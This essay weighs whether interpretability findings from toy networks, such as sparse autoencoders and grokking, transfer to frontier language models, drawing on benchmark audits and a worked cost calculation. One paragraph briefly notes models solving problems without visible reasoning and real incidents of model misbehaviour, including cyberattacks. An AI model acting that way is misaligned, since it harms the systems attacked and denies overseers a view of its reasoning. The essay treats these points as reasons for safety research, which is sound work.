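Someone could argue, with some justification, that sparse autoencoders are themselves a disappointment from toy research. Their rationale is superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction shared among many neurons. Anthropic developed this idea in networks of 2 to 40 neurons. In November 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discussed new claims by the company Goodfire that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one of its tests, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. If that holds widely, part of the case for autoencoders was weaker than it looked. But it was tasks with a clear measure of success that revealed the problem, after months of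 work on large models had not.

#### Tests that need testing

A numerical score can be a poor test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the field's standard measures of autoencoder quality. One of them removes the directions linked to a category, such as a profession, and checks that this harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for the others. At one setting the score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Chanin also compared four similar designs, training each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven just measured reconstruction. On several others, the best-scoring design differed for each random start.

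The best arguments for working on frontier models don't depend on how well toy findings have carried over to large models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term plan to decompose models fully. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science. It changed its priorities because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and because investigators need to explain real incidents of misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems.

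### What toy work yields without a counterpart

A toy finding can be useful even if nothing in a large model matches it, because it can give researchers a hypothesis specific enough to disprove. When Feucht and colleagues studied sums of months in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, they could test whether the model used the toy circuit's rotation. Without that hypothesis to rule out, they might not have noticed that the model uses ordinary addition instead.

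Small systems with known answers can also expose faults in a method. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial internal states from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave four designs of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active directions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real models, all four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. In a real model, where nobody knows the true directions, researchers could have mistaken the 71% for success.

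The team then tested its suspicion on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B by comparing fully trained autoencoders with versions that had parts held at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification with a few directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. These scores therefore can't establish whether trained autoencoders learn anything real.

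A toy test is more informative the more closely it resembles the real problem. Earlier tests on artificial data typically used about twice as many directions as dimensions, which makes the directions easier to recover, so passing those tests gave little reason for confidence. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many directions as dimensions, a ratio common in practice.

A method's failure in a toy model is usually more informative than its success. *Not playing around*, a neuroscience essay in The Transmitter, argues that if a method fails in a toy model, it is hard to see why the problem would vanish at scale. In its example, researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time gives a false picture of how the network works. They developed a way to silence combinations of elements instead, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion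 parameters. However, a method that fails in a toy model may still work in a large one if it exploits structure that the toy lacks. The artificial directions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* were random, while concepts in a language model are related to one another. Chanin used artificial data with hierarchies and correlations, which reduces this difference but does not eliminate it.

Toy work can also show that an inference is invalid. Fu and colleagues used only numbers on a line to show that a strong Fourier peak doesn't guarantee a usable remainder. A counterexample like this applies to models of any size, because it refutes the reasoning and doesn't depend on what large models contain. Such warnings are therefore the most dependable results of toy research when an effect has no counterpart in large models.

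#### Benefits claimed afterwards

Almost any finished project can claim to have produced ideas, methods or lessons. Jeffares and van der Schaar parody the same habit in explanations. They counted the prime numbers among a network's rounded weights and found that the count tracked test performance through both double descent and grokking, although it is absurd as an explanation of either. Anyone who checks enough quantities afterwards will find one that fits, and a search through enough later papers will likewise find one that a toy result seems to have inspired.

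It is hard to tell what would have happened without the toy result. Korznikov and colleagues based one of their random comparisons on the suspicion that autoencoders undergo lazy training, in which features barely change. This idea may have come from grokking research, since they cite Kumar and colleagues, who used it to explain grokking. But they also cite a 2019 paper on lazy training, which appeared before anyone had reported grokking, so they could have had the idea anyway.

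The objection is strongest against vague benefits that nobody has measured, such as practice in reverse-engineering. It is weaker where later researchers took a specific prediction from a toy model and tested it on a large one, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with the Clock. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves think that much of the practical value of grokking, double descent and lottery tickets came as a by-product. Work on grokking, for example, led Prieto and colleagues to a numerically more stable replacement for the softmax. Jeffares and van der Schaar also consider the reply that nobody can predict which research will be useful, and answer that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one.

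### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula makes it easier to see what the disagreement turns on. For a toy project,

value per month = (chance of transfer × value if it transfers) / (months of toy work + months of checking at scale).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a result that holds in frontier models is worth 100 points. A toy project takes two months, checking its result at scale takes four more, and the result has a 15% chance of transferring. This approach yields an average of 0.15 × 100 / 6 = 2.5 points a month. A project that starts on a frontier model takes ten months and has a 40% chance of producing an equally valuable result, so it yields an average of 0.40 × 100 / 10 = 4 points a month.

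| Assumptions | Toy project | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Nobody counts the cost of checking at scale | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| The chance of transfer is 30% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| A quick test comes before the full check | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The frontier project has only a 20% chance of success | 2.5 | 2.0 |

If the other numbers stay fixed, the ranking reverses when the chance of transfer passes 24%. Based on the six famous cases, that chance is 17% if only full matches count and at least 67% if partial matches also count, so we can't tell from these cases which kind of project is better. A partial match is also usually worth less than a full one, so counting partial matches as successes should lower the average value assigned to a success.

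The time it takes to check whether a finding transfers matters as much. Toy projects look quick partly because researchers often leave this check to someone else. In the fourth row, a half-month test rules out four in five of the findings that would not transfer and none of those that would. Only 32% of projects then need the full check, which reduces the average time per project from 6 months to about 3.8 and makes the two options equal.

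The effort needed to check a toy result in a large model varies greatly with the kind of claim. Researchers can test a claim about how a finished model works on an existing open model. Each autoencoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so 60 of them would need only about 720 processor hours. To test a claim about what happens during training, such as grokking, researchers need saved copies of a model from a suitable training run, or a new run. Other things being equal, toy work on finished circuits is therefore easier to justify than toy work on training.

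By-products can also reverse the ranking. If every toy project yielded useful warnings or methods worth 9 points, whether or not its effect transferred, and frontier projects yielded none, a toy project would be worth as much as a frontier project. Frontier projects have by-products too, however, and if both kinds yielded the same amount, the two would be equal only at 22.5 points each, almost a quarter of a full success.

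The formula compares average projects, but a researcher choosing what to do next needs to know what one more project would add. Both sides believe their own approach has too few people, though neither offers a count. The DeepMind team thinks most of the field already prefers basic science. Hilton thinks researchers who aim for full understanding have put too little work into slightly complex models and too much into partial explanations of enormous ones. Both could be right, since much of the basic science concerns large models.

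### Rules that the three views could share

People who disagree about these numbers could still share some working rules. The table gives the answers that seem to follow from each view.

| Rule | Start from frontier models | Start from toys | Let large models choose the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the finding early in a pretrained model | Yes, as a condition of starting | Usually, but not where the aim is to understand tiny networks completely first | Yes, because the effect came from such a model |
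| State in advance what would count as a counterpart | Yes, preferably as a proxy task | Yes, if a partial match can still count for something | Yes, because the explanation has to predict something at scale |
| Compare every method with the simplest alternative | Yes | Yes for tools, though an explanation may have no simpler rival | Yes |
| Stop after a fixed time without a useful result | Yes, after about two weeks | No, because full explanations can take far longer | Perhaps, if the effect will not appear in a small model |

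Most projects could test early with little effort. Work like Hilton's is an exception because it rests on the view that researchers probably can't fully understand a language model until they can easily understand networks with a few hundred parameters. A quick check on a pretrained model would neither support nor refute that view, so such projects need a demanding test on the small network itself.

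Stating the criterion in advance would have prevented several of the disputes over grokking and addition. For the Clock, researchers could specify how far the answer must move when they rotate the represented sum, and how large a change to the model's internal state they will allow. Feucht and colleagues had to strengthen the waves tenfold, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether that counts. For grokking, researchers could set the thresholds for memorizing and generalizing before looking at the curves. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend such preregistration, which is routine in some other sciences. Researchers could still report unplanned matches, as long as they label them as unplanned.

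They also want researchers to publish negative results and catalogue the exact settings in which each effect appears. If teams registered each search for an effect from toy networks in large models before running it, and reported the result either way, a few years of entries would give the first usable estimate of how often such effects carry over and under which conditions.
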